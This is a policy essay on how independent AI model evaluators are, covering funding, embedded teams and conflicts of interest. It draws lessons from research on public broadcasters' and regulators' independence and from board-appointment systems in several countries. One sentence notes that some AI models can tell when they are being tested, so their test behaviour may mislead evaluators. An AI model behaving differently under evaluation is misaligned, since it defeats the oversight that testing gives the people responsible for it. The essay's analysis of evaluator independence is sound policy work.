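Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Yet an embedded team works on the company's machines, inside its building, and would have to stop if the company asked it to leave. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but it gives the company a say in who evaluates it.

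Companies' power to choose their evaluators may give them more influence than paying them does. An AI auditor's reputation depends on working with the most advanced models, and only a few companies have them. Auditors therefore have reason to be agreeable even when they work for free. Other business ties add to this pressure. Anthropic has brought in Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership with it in December 2025 to sell AI services to large companies. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

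Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its staff now know how much a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth.

Friendships and past jobs are harder to regulate than contracts. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges adds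 that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

Political opponents can use the same networks to discredit evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Evaluators are therefore suspected both of being too friendly with AI companies and of fearing AI too much. Collin Burns's brief time at the US centre shows that a government can act on such suspicions without publishing a rule about them.

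### When sponsors paid for public television

American public broadcasting has had a similar problem with commercial funders. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability* (Benson, Powers and Neff, 2017) reports that it received only about $3 of public money per person a year, against about $100 for British public broadcasting. Stations made up the difference with donations and sponsorship. In 2012 the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), the national network, created a series on the US economy that was sponsored by Dow Chemical and closely followed the company's business interests. In 2013 Lockheed Martin, an arms company that makes drones, funded a documentary about drones. *Pension Peril*, a 2014 series on the problems caused by public employees' pensions, was funded by a billionaire's foundation that was lobbying state legislatures to cut those pensions.

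PBS's ombudsman wrote that the scandals exposed "ethical compromises in funding arrangements" and a lack of real transparency for viewers. By paying for one subject and not another, sponsors could influence what viewers heard about without editing a script. AI companies can similarly influence what gets tested when they agree on the scope of an assessment. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, for example, but only within one training run.

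PBS already had a rule, the "perception test", against funding that would lead reasonable viewers to conclude that a funder had bought influence over a programme. The rule failed to keep *Pension Peril* off the air. WNET, the New York station behind the series, returned the $3.5 million grant only after the journalist David Sirota exposed the source of the money in 2014. The standard was useful once an outsider had the facts, but the station had a strong reason not to apply it strictly to its own funding. An AI auditor that judges its own conflicts of interest will have the same problem.

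France tried to separate commercial and public-service television by placing extra public-service duties on channels with little or no advertising, such as France 3 and the French-German channel ARTE. This protected some programmes but did little for France 2, a public channel that carried advertising. Benson and colleagues cite research that found only minor differences between the evening news on France 2 and on its private rival TF1. In 2009 France ended advertising on its public channels after 8 p.m., with state money to replace the lost income. This reduced some of the advertisers' influence but made the broadcaster more dependent on the government.

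Public money can sometimes support better work than private money. A producer of *Frontline*, PBS's investigative series, said that corporate sponsors and large donors had been even less willing than the government to support critical programmes. This is an argument for state funding of AI evaluators, despite what happened to the US centre in 2026.

### Would strict separation leave evaluators ignorant?

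Many people in the field argue that evaluators must be close to the industry because the knowledge they need exists only there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case well. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider who sees only the model can't judge those. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may be misleading.

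These are strong reasons for access, and METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates supports them. But they don't justify letting a company choose its auditor, approve individual staff or have the final word on redactions. Similarly, a tax inspector's need to see a firm's accounts doesn't entitle the firm to choose the inspector.

The argument about expertise is weaker than the one about access. AISI's publicly paid staff have found flaws that the companies then fixed, so the skills exist outside the industry. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for an AI company or will want to. A rule that excluded all of them would leave evaluators short of the people best able to notice what a company has left out.

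### Rules for conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, and METR's statement about its staff's friendships is more candid than most organisations would be. Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight, but it doesn't remove the reason for bias. It should also cover funding, free computing, job offers and talks about a purchase.

Recusal means staff with a conflict of interest step aside from a particular assessment. AISI could probably manage this, since a tester who used to work at Anthropic could examine OpenAI's models instead. METR would find it much harder because it is small and conflicts are common among its staff, so a strict rule might leave nobody to do the work.

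Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a company and its evaluator. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include such periods as well as conflict disclosures. The wait matters most for evaluators who want to join a company, because someone hoping for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to please OpenAI now. For people moving from a company to an evaluator, recusal from testing their old employer's models would solve most of the problem with less burden. Long waits would deter good recruits, particularly because a year away from the field leaves someone badly out of date. Six months to a year, with pay, seems a reasonable compromise for senior testers.

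All of these measures let companies pick their own auditors, even the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which are demanding in other respects. The alternative is for a third party to assign auditors, and the best evidence for it comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

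The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. The repeat measurements probably mattered a lot, and they would be difficult to copy for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive and have no agreed method to settle it. There are also too few qualified auditors for a real lottery. A workable version might let a company reject one or two names from a short list on security grounds, with the auditor's fee paid from a central fund.

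Whoever kept that list would gain power over every auditor who wanted to be on it. If a ministry kept it, auditors would depend less on AI companies but would have a new reason to worry about what ministers thought of them.

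## Do legal protections make public broadcasters independent in practice?

Legal protections seem to make public broadcasters modestly more independent. It probably matters more whether a country's politicians generally respect the law and whether its journalists have professional standards that politicians recognise. The most direct evidence is Hanretty's 2009 comparison of 36 broadcasters, which relies on a rough measure of independence.

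### Counting how long chief executives last

Nobody can follow the daily decisions of hundreds of journalists in dozens of countries. Hanretty therefore borrowed a substitute from research on central banks, which is how often the chief executive changes. It combines two numbers. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stay. Vulnerability is the share of government changes after which the chief executive also changed within six months. Hanretty averaged the two and subtracted the result from one:

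independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) / 2

The reasoning is that a new chief executive knows too little about the broadcaster to defend it. If chief executives regularly change after a new government takes office, the government probably influenced the change.

In the 1980s, directors-general of the Greek broadcaster ERT lasted eight months on average, a turnover rate of 1.5 a year. Even if none had left soon after a change of government, ERT would have scored 1 − 1.5/2, or 0.25. All 36 broadcasters in the study scored higher, from 0.27 for Bulgarian state television to 0.96 for Switzerland's SRG SSR. The BBC scored 0.89.

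But ERT was not one of the 36. Hanretty included only broadcasters with available information about both their laws and their chief executives, and acknowledges that this probably left out some of the least independent, naming Greece and Turkey. A sample with few of the worst cases is weak evidence of how protections fail. It also covers fewer than 36 broadcasters, because Italy's Rai and France Télévision each appear twice, under different laws.

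The scores roughly match public opinion. In polls, 42% of respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government and 38% thought the same of Denmark's public broadcaster, DR, while only 4.1% of Italians considered Rai "outside of politics". The match is some reassurance about the scores, but the polls asked different questions, and the Italian one was about 16 years older than the British one.

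Hanretty's own national histories revealed several errors in the scores. Rai's score fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a 1993 reform, even though the political parties lost influence over its hiring. One earlier director-general, Biagio Agnes, had lasted so long partly because the parties couldn't agree on a new board. DR scored the same as the BBC, but Hanretty found politicians much more involved in DR's board. Both broadcasters lost their directors-general in 2004 after angering their governments over the Iraq war, but the BBC's left only after a judicial inquiry, while DR's board acted alone.

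The six-month limit causes other mistakes. When Silvio Berlusconi won power in 2001, the existing Rai board had nine months of its term left, so the upheaval that followed came too late to count. Three presidents of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributes federal money to American stations, resigned in the July before a close presidential election. They may have been anticipating pressure, which the vulnerability figure can't measure.

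Chief executives may also keep their jobs by doing as they are told. Hanretty thinks this is rare, because only 12 of the 266 in the data stayed longer than 12 years. That is weak evidence, since an executive who stayed only five years could also have been obedient. In a later British Academy report, *Public service broadcasting’s continued rude health*, Hanretty warned against reading much into differences between scores above 0.85, a range that includes 13 of the 36 broadcasters. The measure is more useful for identifying broadcasters with problems than for ranking those with high scores.

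Measuring independence by director turnover would work badly for a young AI evaluation body. Chris Fall's three months as director would sharply lower the US centre's score, whether the White House had pushed him out or the job was always temporary.

### Thirteen legal protections

Hanretty scored each broadcaster's legal position on 13 items, from 0 for the least protection to 1 for the most. Each of the last three rows of the table counts as two items, one for the board and one for the chief executive or management.

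| Legal provision | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | In person, more than once a year | No duty to report |
| Reporting to parliament | In person, more than once a year | No duty to report |
| Borrowing | Needs a minister's permission | Unrestricted |
| New operations and subcontracting | Need a minister's approval | Unrestricted |
| Ownership | State owns all or most of it | Independent foundation |
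| Length of service contract with the state | Under three years | Over six years |
| Funding | Annual grant from parliament | Licence fee that rises automatically |
| Term of office | No fixed term | Over six years |
| Who appoints | One or two ministers | The broadcaster itself or another independent body |
| Dismissal | Whenever the appointing body likes | Not possible |

Seven items concern ways to punish or reward a broadcaster, and six concern appointments. Hanretty averaged each group, then averaged the two figures. The final scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.82.

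Some of the scoring is debatable. For example, boards appointed by parliament score higher than boards appointed by ministers, but Hanretty's later chapter found that parliaments produced more partisan boards. Countries that protect appointments also tend to limit punishments (the two halves of the index have a correlation of 0.91), so the study can show whether the protections help as a package but not which ones are responsible.

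AISI would score close to zero, because it has no board or statute of its own and no law fixes its director's term. Most of the least protected broadcasters in the study had considerably more legal protection.

### What the regression found

Hanretty tested legal protection against three other possible explanations for independence: the size of the market for news, how far apart a country's parties are, and how politicised its civil service is. The test used a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others stay the same. Hanretty used newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975 to represent the size of the news market, and added a term to correct for communist governments, which had inflated circulation.

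| Factor | Coefficient with all factors | Coefficient in final model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 0.322 (p = 0.087) | 0.411 (p = 0.020) |
| Newspaper circulation (logarithm) | 0.109 (p = 0.051) | 0.125 (p = 0.007) |
| Party polarisation | 0.001 (p = 0.951) | Left out |
| Civil service free of political interference | 0.031 (p = 0.142) | Left out |
| Correction for post-communist countries | −0.037 (p < 0.001) | −0.038 (p < 0.001) |
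| Share of variation explained (adjusted R²) | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The link between legal protection and independence is statistically significant only in the final model, where its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if there were really no link, the chance of seeing one at least this strong would be less than 5%. Moving from the weakest law in the sample to the strongest is associated with a rise of about 0.28 in independence, slightly less than the gap between the BBC and South Africa's SABC. People in some countries bought several times as many newspapers as in others, and a fivefold increase is associated with a rise of about 0.20. According to Hanretty's British Academy report, the news market explains about twice as much of the variation in independence as the law does.

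Hanretty concludes that party polarisation and a partisan civil service have no effect. The estimate for polarisation is close to zero, but "no effect" is too strong for the civil service, because that estimate is in the expected direction and the model fitted slightly worse without the two factors. With only 36 cases, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect.

The thesis also overstates how much legal protection can achieve. Its coefficient implies that going from no protection to full protection would raise a typical broadcaster's independence by 0.41 on a scale from zero to one. That is a large rise, but much smaller than the one Hanretty describes, from negligible to almost total independence.

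A new law gave Spain's broadcaster, RTVE, a board of 12 members, whom parliament nominated for a single six-year term. This raised its legal score from 0.5 to 0.8, and Hanretty predicted that its independence would rise from 0.49 to 0.78. Multiplying the 0.3 increase in the legal score by the model's coefficient gives a rise of only 0.12, to about 0.61. The 0.78 figure appears to be what the model predicts for a typical broadcaster with that law and Spain's low newspaper readership. Under its old law, RTVE had been less independent than the model predicted, and a new law wouldn't necessarily remove the cause.

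The link between law and independence might not be causal, because a government that respects its broadcaster may both write a good law and leave the broadcaster alone. Hanretty replies that laws are hard to change and outlast the governments that pass them, and that most of the reforms in the study had reduced politicians' power. Australia and New Zealand abolished their licence fees because collecting them had stopped being worthwhile, not to punish the broadcasters.

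That reply was reasonable in 2009, but governments in Hungary and Poland have since rewritten their broadcasting laws to take control of public broadcasters. Poland's TVP had scored a respectable 0.75 before the government took control.

### Regulators and respect for the law

Regulatory agencies offer a second test. Like AI evaluation bodies, and unlike broadcasters, they have technical staff who examine companies. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop studied 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries, in fields such as competition, energy and food safety. They used the same two measures of turnover and vulnerability, with data on 321 chief executives.

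The study found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent. But an agency with clearly better protection than average (by one standard deviation) scored only about 0.2 higher on an independence scale whose standard deviation was 0.82. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, went with a rise more than twice as large. Agencies were also more independent where more parties had to agree before the government could act. This is a disadvantage for AISI, since one party usually governs Britain alone.

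Hanretty and Koop found a raw correlation of just 0.03 between agencies' legal protection and their actual independence, so the strength of an agency's statute alone was almost no guide to how independent it was. Legal protection showed a benefit only when they compared agencies in similar political conditions. One likely explanation is that countries with less respect for the law write stronger guarantees, perhaps because they need them more.

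Even the modest effect of legal protection depends somewhat on the time window used. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, the p-values for legal protection rose to slightly above 0.10. The effect of the rule of law is more robust but less useful to reformers, because no minister can create the rule of law by passing an act. Hanretty and Koop calculated that to make its financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

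An agency's age made no detectable difference in their data, although they cite earlier work by Martino Maggetti that found it did. Maggetti also found that belonging to a European network of regulators mattered. This is mildly encouraging for AI evaluation bodies, which are very young but already have an international network.

Researchers have not settled how to score laws for independence. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop examined 175 agencies worldwide and argued that existing indices had serious flaws. When they tested the European agencies, they left out how the head and board are appointed, because appointment methods either didn't fit with the other protections or couldn't be clearly ranked from weak to strong. Fixed terms and bans on holding other government posts fitted much better. These results show which rules tend to appear together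 in strong statutes, but they don't show which rules stop a minister from interfering.

### Comparing whole countries

Benson and colleagues started from the broadcasters that scholars most admire, those of the United Kingdom, Germany and the Nordic countries, and asked what their laws had in common. They compared them with six systems that had struggled more, using official documents, existing research and correspondence with 33 scholars and regulators. They recommend four things:

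- funding fixed for several years at a time
- a charter that limits partisan influence and requires varied, high-quality programmes
- an oversight body at arm's length from government, with staggered terms and several different appointing authorities
- audience councils and surveys, so that the broadcaster answers to the public as well as to politicians

Their funding figures, mostly from 2011 to 2015, list the six admired systems first.

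| Country | Public money per person (US$) | Licence fee or similar | Fixed for several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 177 | Yes | No |
| Germany | 135 | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | 123 | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | 112 | Yes | No |
| Sweden | 111 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 82 | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | 67 | No | Yes |
| Japan | 43 | Yes | No |
| Canada | 31 | No | No |
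| New Zealand | 25 | No | No |
| United States | 3 | No | No |

The pattern is clearest for funding levels, since every admired system received more money per person than any system outside that group. It is weaker for the number of years funding was set in advance. Norway and Finland did well without multi-year funding, and the Netherlands struggled despite having it, although Benson and colleagues elsewhere describe Dutch funding as typically annual. Multi-year funding may well help, but these figures don't show that a broadcaster needs it.

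Benson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not random, and they didn't collect new data on what the broadcasters put on air. Rich, stable democracies have many things in common besides their broadcasting laws, and any of those could explain the broadcasters' good reputations. The recommendations are therefore best read as a description of what good systems usually do. Their advice on funding also fits poorly with Hanretty's histories of six broadcasters, which suggest that politicians' control over the money explains little about independence.

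Comparing more countries doesn't solve this problem. Neff and Pickard (2021) correlated 33 countries' scores on the Economist's Democracy Index with the funding and legal protection their public media received. Neff told the Annenberg School for Communication, in *Public Media Can Improve Our 'Flawed' Democracy*, that they had chosen countries from all seven of the index's world regions but favoured democracies over authoritarian states. Nieman Lab summed up the result as public media being "correlated with healthy democracies".

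Strong public media may make democracies healthier, but healthy democracies are also more likely to fund public media and not interfere with them. Part of the correlation may also arise because the Democracy Index includes media freedom. The study is better evidence that the two are correlated than that a government could improve one by changing the other.

Šimunjak's *Monitoring Political Independence of Public Service Media* covered 19 EU member states. Šimunjak's working paper, *Comparative analysis of risks for political independence of public service media* (2016), found that these states funded their broadcasters in very different ways, and that there were many risks both in the rules on governance and funding and in how governments applied them. Looking at both helps separate bad rules from good rules that officials ignore. But these risks are only opportunities for interference, and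 listing them doesn't show how often politicians interfered.

Recent European work repeatedly discusses the gap between public broadcasters' independence in law and in practice. *Governance and independence of public service media*, a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory by Cabrera Blázquez, Cappello and colleagues, starts from this distinction. *Pressure on Public Media* (2025), by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes an offensive by certain political forces against public broadcasters across Europe.

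The EU has since raised the legal standard. Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, in force since 8 August 2025, requires member states to protect the editorial and operational independence of their public media. If law has a large effect, broadcasters in countries with weaker protections should become noticeably more independent over the next few years. It is too early to tell whether they will, and researchers will lack an obvious comparison group because the duty took effect in every member state at once.

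### Why newspaper readers mattered

Newspaper sales in 1975 predict whether politicians interfere with a television station, and Hanretty thinks professional standards explain the connection. Large newspaper markets supported more full-time journalists, who formed associations and wrote rules partly to raise their status. These markets also supported press agencies, which sold the same stories to newspapers of different political views. Slanted stories would have lost an agency customers, so agencies had a commercial reason to write neutral copy in a standard form.

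Broadcasters could then adopt these professional standards. The law already makes interference harder, and common standards also reduce what a politician gains by replacing one journalist with another, because the replacement would report the story in much the same way. Managers can also cite the standards when a minister complains.

Sweden fits this account best. Its press agency, TT, had grown out of two rivals that backed opposite sides in the First World War, so officials trusted it not to favour either side. TT supplied the early radio news, and the broadcaster later adapted rules that the national press club had written. The BBC also took its early news from press agencies, and Reuters advised it on style.

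Spain and Italy also had press agencies, but Spain's answered to the ministry that supervised the broadcaster and Italy's relied heavily on government subsidies, so using their copy would not have reassured people about a broadcaster's independence. In Italy the state also set up an official Order of Journalists, which restricted entry to the profession but had no written code on content until 1993. Until then, Italian journalists had professional privileges but lacked written rules that might have protected them.

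Ireland had no press agency of its own, but its broadcaster, RTÉ, learned from the BBC. RTÉ seems to have copied its agreement with the political parties on who could appear from a British one. When politicians complained that RTÉ had broken this agreement by inviting the head of a farmers' association, RTÉ showed them that the agreement covered only politicians.

Danish law required DR, the country's public broadcaster, to be *alsidig*, or "many-sided". The left took this to mean that DR should seek out unusual views, while conservatives thought it should reflect majority opinion. DR didn't adopt a general code of ethics until 2003. In March of that year, the culture minister wrote to DR's chairman that the cabinet found the broadcaster's Iraq coverage "extremely one-sided" and that the foreign minister had suggested privatising DR.

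DR also had weak chief executives for most of its history. In other countries, the written rules that lasted came from directors-general who stayed long enough to enforce them, such as John Reith at the BBC and Olof Rydbeck in Sweden. One Rai board was determined to introduce new rules, but it lasted only a year. Long terms and protection from dismissal give managers time to establish standards, so the law also has an indirect role that the regression can't separate out.

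The evidence for the whole chain is patchy. Sweden is the only clear case of a broadcaster borrowing journalists' rules to protect itself, and Hanretty concedes that elsewhere the process may have been too slow to observe directly. There is better evidence that rules help managers deal with complaints, though they have limits. The BBC cited its editorial guidelines to defend its Iraq reporting, but its chairman and director-general still had to resign after the inquiry.

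### What could do the same for AI evaluators?

The closest equivalent of a press agency's neutral copy would be a shared test standard. Before seeing a model, evaluators would agree which tests to run, how many attempts the model gets and what score would justify a warning. A minister who replaced the director would then get much the same report from the new one. AISI's Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, already lets outsiders repeat some tests in the same way. But it doesn't settle which tests matter or what a result means, the judgements governments and companies are most likely to dispute.

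The standards also need an owner that neither governments nor companies could easily control, as Spain's state-run press agency shows. NIST has the expertise to write standards for AI testing, but it answers to the Commerce Secretary. AI companies know the technology best, but they would be writing the standards for testing their own systems. The international network of institutes is a better candidate because no single government runs it, though all its members still depend on governments.

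A professional code could cover matters that technical standards leave open. It might require evaluators to report tests that found nothing, say how much time and access they had, and mark conclusions that rest on evidence the public can't see. METR and Transluce have already promised or done some of this voluntarily. Italy's experience suggests that such a code should come before any official licence for AI auditors, because a licence alone would only limit who can do the work.

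Evaluators should also be careful about promising balance. Hanretty argues that when a broadcaster commits to impartiality, politicians can infer that any competent journalist would report a story in roughly the same way. If it commits to pluralism instead, they can infer that the result depends on who is reporting, which gives every party a reason to fight over jobs. An AI evaluation body that hired equal numbers of optimists and pessimists about AI would create the same reason to fight over its jobs. It would do better to hire people who can follow a published method whatever they expect to find.

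Having several evaluators would also help. If AISI, METR and a European institute all test the same model, a government gains little by silencing one, and people will question an outlying result. This works only if the company can't choose the most lenient evaluator. It also requires more qualified people than the field has now, and more employers for them outside the AI companies. Broadcast journalists could work for newspapers instead, and newspapers gave them a profession to belong to, but many AI evaluators' best alternative is a job at a company they test.

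Professional standards would protect AI evaluators less well than they protected journalists, because they work mainly by persuading politicians that reporters aren't biased against them. A minister who has just welcomed an AI company's investment may accept that a critical report on its new model is fair and still want to suppress it, and a rigorous report would do more damage than a sloppy one. Standards would make the findings harder to discredit, but the evaluator would still need legal protection to publish them.

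## Who should appoint and dismiss the leaders?

An AI evaluation body would probably be safest under a small board drawn from several sources, with ministers choosing no more than a third of the members. The board would hire the director, whom it could dismiss only for serious cause. Looser arrangements have given ministers most of what they wanted from broadcasters. British ministers influenced the choice of a BBC chair at almost every stage without their department breaking the appointments code, and Australian ministers lawfully ignored the panel meant to restrain them. American reformers have a further problem because the Supreme Court struck down the usual protection against dismissal in June 2026.

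### Britain: an open competition, then the minister chooses

The British government picks the BBC's chair and one board member for each of the UK's four nations. The board chooses its other members. In the Commissioner for Public Appointments' *Decision Notice* (2023), the barrister Adam Heppinstall reconstructed how Richard Sharp became chair in 2021:

1. Ministers agreed the job description and the pay. They didn't use a search firm, although officials had argued strongly for one.
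2. The Prime Minister's office proposed all three independent members of the interview panel. None of them was on the officials' lists.
3. Newspapers named the government's preferred candidates. Officials suggested phoning other possible applicants to show that the contest was open, and ministers decided against it.
4. The panel cut 23 applicants to a shortlist of eight and, after interviews, judged five of them fit for the job. It knew that Sharp was the only one with ministers' support.
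5. The culture secretary chose Sharp a day after receiving the five names, and the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, agreed a week later.
6. A committee of MPs questioned Sharp and approved the appointment two days afterwards.

Heppinstall found that the department had complied with the code and that its officials had run a good process. The breach was Sharp's failure to tell the panel about two contacts with Johnson. In the first, he told Johnson that he planned to apply. In the second, he said he would try to introduce someone offering help with Johnson's personal finances to the head of the civil service. Sharp said he left out the second contact inadvertently. Heppinstall made no finding about whether Sharp was independent in office. Sharp resigned on the day the notice came out.

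Sharp's resignation makes the system look stricter than it is. The code allows ministers to appoint someone with a conflict of interest if the candidate declares it and officials make suitable arrangements. If he had disclosed both contacts, ministers could still have chosen him from a list drawn up by a panel that the Prime Minister's office had largely selected.

In November 2025 the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after newspapers published a memo accusing the BBC of bias. In *Public service media*, Born and Lewis describe a public debate over whether political appointees on the board had caused the resignations. Much of the debate was about Robbie Gibb, a former communications director for the Conservative Prime Minister Theresa May. Gibb appeared before MPs that month, as did the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, and the memo's author, Michael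 Prescott (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of the BBC*, 2025). Born and Lewis blame the appointment system for making people suspect that political appointees were responsible, though they don't say that the suspicion was correct. Such suspicion harms the BBC even if every board member behaved properly.

By then Labour was in power, but it could not simply replace its predecessor's choices. The MP Wera Hobhouse referred to "the absence of the ability to remove certain members" in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *BBC Leadership* (2025). Protection against dismissal also protects loyalists after the government that chose them has left office, so its value depends on the quality of the original appointments.

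The UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board. *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026), by the think tank Demos, reports that the committee also wanted the government to consider a way to remove board members. That power would be dangerous if ministers held it. Demos proposes an independent appointments commission and a separate panel to investigate complaints about conduct. VLV (2026), which represents listeners and viewers, also wants to take appointments away from the ministry. The campaigners quoted in the Media Reform Coalition's *MPs’ proposals fail to match the scale of crises facing the BBC* thought the committee had been "worryingly complacent".

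### Australia: a panel that ministers can bypass

Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, has had a nomination panel since 2012. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Information about the merit-based selection process* (2025), the most senior civil servant in the Prime Minister's department appoints three or four people to the panel for up to three years. When a board seat needs filling, the panel advertises it, assesses applicants against criteria the minister has set, and sends the minister at least three names with a written comparison.

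The minister can then choose someone else, but must give the Prime Minister written reasons and present reasons to both houses of parliament within 15 sitting days of the appointment. The Prime Minister chooses the chair and must first consult the leader of the opposition, but doesn't need the opposition's agreement.

Ministers often used this freedom. The Guardian's *ABC board members appointed by Fifield despite being rejected by merit-based panel* (2018) reported that the communications minister, Mitch Fifield, had directly chosen almost all the directors then on the board, including some the panel had rejected. Crikey (2021) reported that a later minister, Paul Fletcher, passed over qualified candidates whom the panel had suggested and chose an ally. It also called Ita Buttrose's 2019 appointment as chair a "captain's pick", an Australian term for a leader's personal decision.

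Buttrose showed her independence in 2021 by publicly objecting to her exclusion from decisions about new directors, as reported in B&T's *Ita Buttrose Raises Concerns Over ABC Board Selection* (2021). The board had only four members at the time, one short of the minimum. A government can weaken a board by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

The panel has worked when ministers wanted it to. TV Tonight's *New ABC board appointments* (2023) reported that both new directors appointed under a new government that year came from the panel's list. But the panel is a weak safeguard because it depends on the minister's goodwill. The minister has to give reasons only after the appointment is final, and a minister with a majority in parliament can put up with brief embarrassment there.

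The law is stricter about former members of parliament and senior political staff, who must wait 12 months and can then join the board only if the panel nominates them. If everyone needed a nomination, the government could no longer bypass the panel when appointing new directors. The Australia Institute's *ABC Board appointments process needs reform to protect independence* proposes a similar change, either abolishing the bypass or allowing it only after genuine consultation with the opposition's spokesperson. Reappointments would need attention too, because they skip the panel and so give directors who want a second five-year term a reason to please the government.

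### Germany: councils drawn from social groups

ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, answers to a television council and a smaller administrative council. The television council elects the director-general and sets general programme guidelines, but doesn't run the broadcaster. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the television council's membership in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014), which is the source of the seat numbers in the table.

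| Source of members | Seats | State-linked, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of the 16 German states | 16 | Yes |
| Federal government | 3 | Yes |
| Political parties | 12 | Yes |
| Local government | 3 | Yes |
| Religious communities | 5 | No |
| Unions, employers, charities and other associations | 22 | No |
| Other areas of society | 16 | No |

State-linked members therefore held 34 of the 77 seats, or 44%. Political influence extended beyond those seats, because the states' premiers directly chose the 16 people in the last row and picked the associations' members from lists of three candidates.

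The case grew out of a dispute over ZDF's chief editor. According to openDemocracy's *Public service broadcasters under pressure*, the premier of Hesse and political allies had blocked the director-general's candidate. The state governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged the broadcasting treaty in court.

The 34 state-linked members made up 44% of the television council, enough to block any candidate for director-general on their own. Electing one took three-fifths of all members, or 47 of 77 votes, so 31 members were enough to prevent it. The European Audiovisual Observatory puts the state-linked share of the administrative council at about 43%, or six of its 14 members, which was also just enough to block a three-fifths vote.

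The court capped state-linked members at one-third of each council and applied the same limit to committees. The cap was meant to stop these members from vetoing decisions and from dominating the informal party groupings, known as "circles of friends", in which council members met beforehand. To decide who counted as state-linked, the judges asked whether a person held political power or competed for an office that carried it. A party's delegate therefore counts, but a university's does not, even if the university is a state institution.

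The judges also stopped premiers from hand-picking the other members. Governments can now reject a group's nominee only in exceptional cases, on specific legal grounds. Council members must be free from instructions, and nobody can dismiss them without an important reason. Under the old treaty, the governments and parties that sent them could recall them at any time. The states had until June 2015 to write new rules. ZDF's television council was due to shrink from 77 members to 60 in January 2016, according to OBSERVACOM's *Public Media in Germany*. With 60 members, it takes 25 to block a three-fifths vote, so the state-linked members, who can number at most 20, cannot block one alone.

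### Sweden: a foundation in between

Sweden puts a foundation between politicians and its public broadcasters. The foundation owns the companies that run radio, television and educational broadcasting. The parties in parliament nominate its board members, and the government formally appoints them for long, overlapping terms. The foundation appoints the companies' boards, which hire the chief executives. A minister who wanted to remove the head of SVT, the television company, would have to work through two boards.

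Sweden's broadcasters have a good record, but the foundation may have contributed little to it. The foundation dates from the 1990s, decades after Olof Rydbeck established the professional rules that Hanretty thinks protected Swedish broadcasting. The parties also still nominate the people at the top. If they wanted partisan broadcasters, the foundation would probably delay them rather than stop them.

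### How long a government needs to win a board

Staggered terms end at different times, so a government can't fill every seat at once. Suppose a board has nine members with six-year terms, the government fills every vacancy, and nobody leaves early. If all nine terms end on the same day, a new government might wait anywhere from a week to almost six years before it can appoint anyone, and then it fills all nine seats at once.

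Now suppose that three terms end every two years. The government needs five seats for a majority, so it has to wait for the second round of vacancies, which brings its total to six. The first round comes within two years of the government taking office and the second comes two years after that, so the wait is between two and four years.

| Length of term | When terms end | Shortest wait for a majority | Longest wait | Average wait |
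|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | All together | None | 6 years | 3 years |
| Six years | Three every two years | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Nine years | All together | None | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| Nine years | One every year | 4 years | 5 years | 4.5 years |

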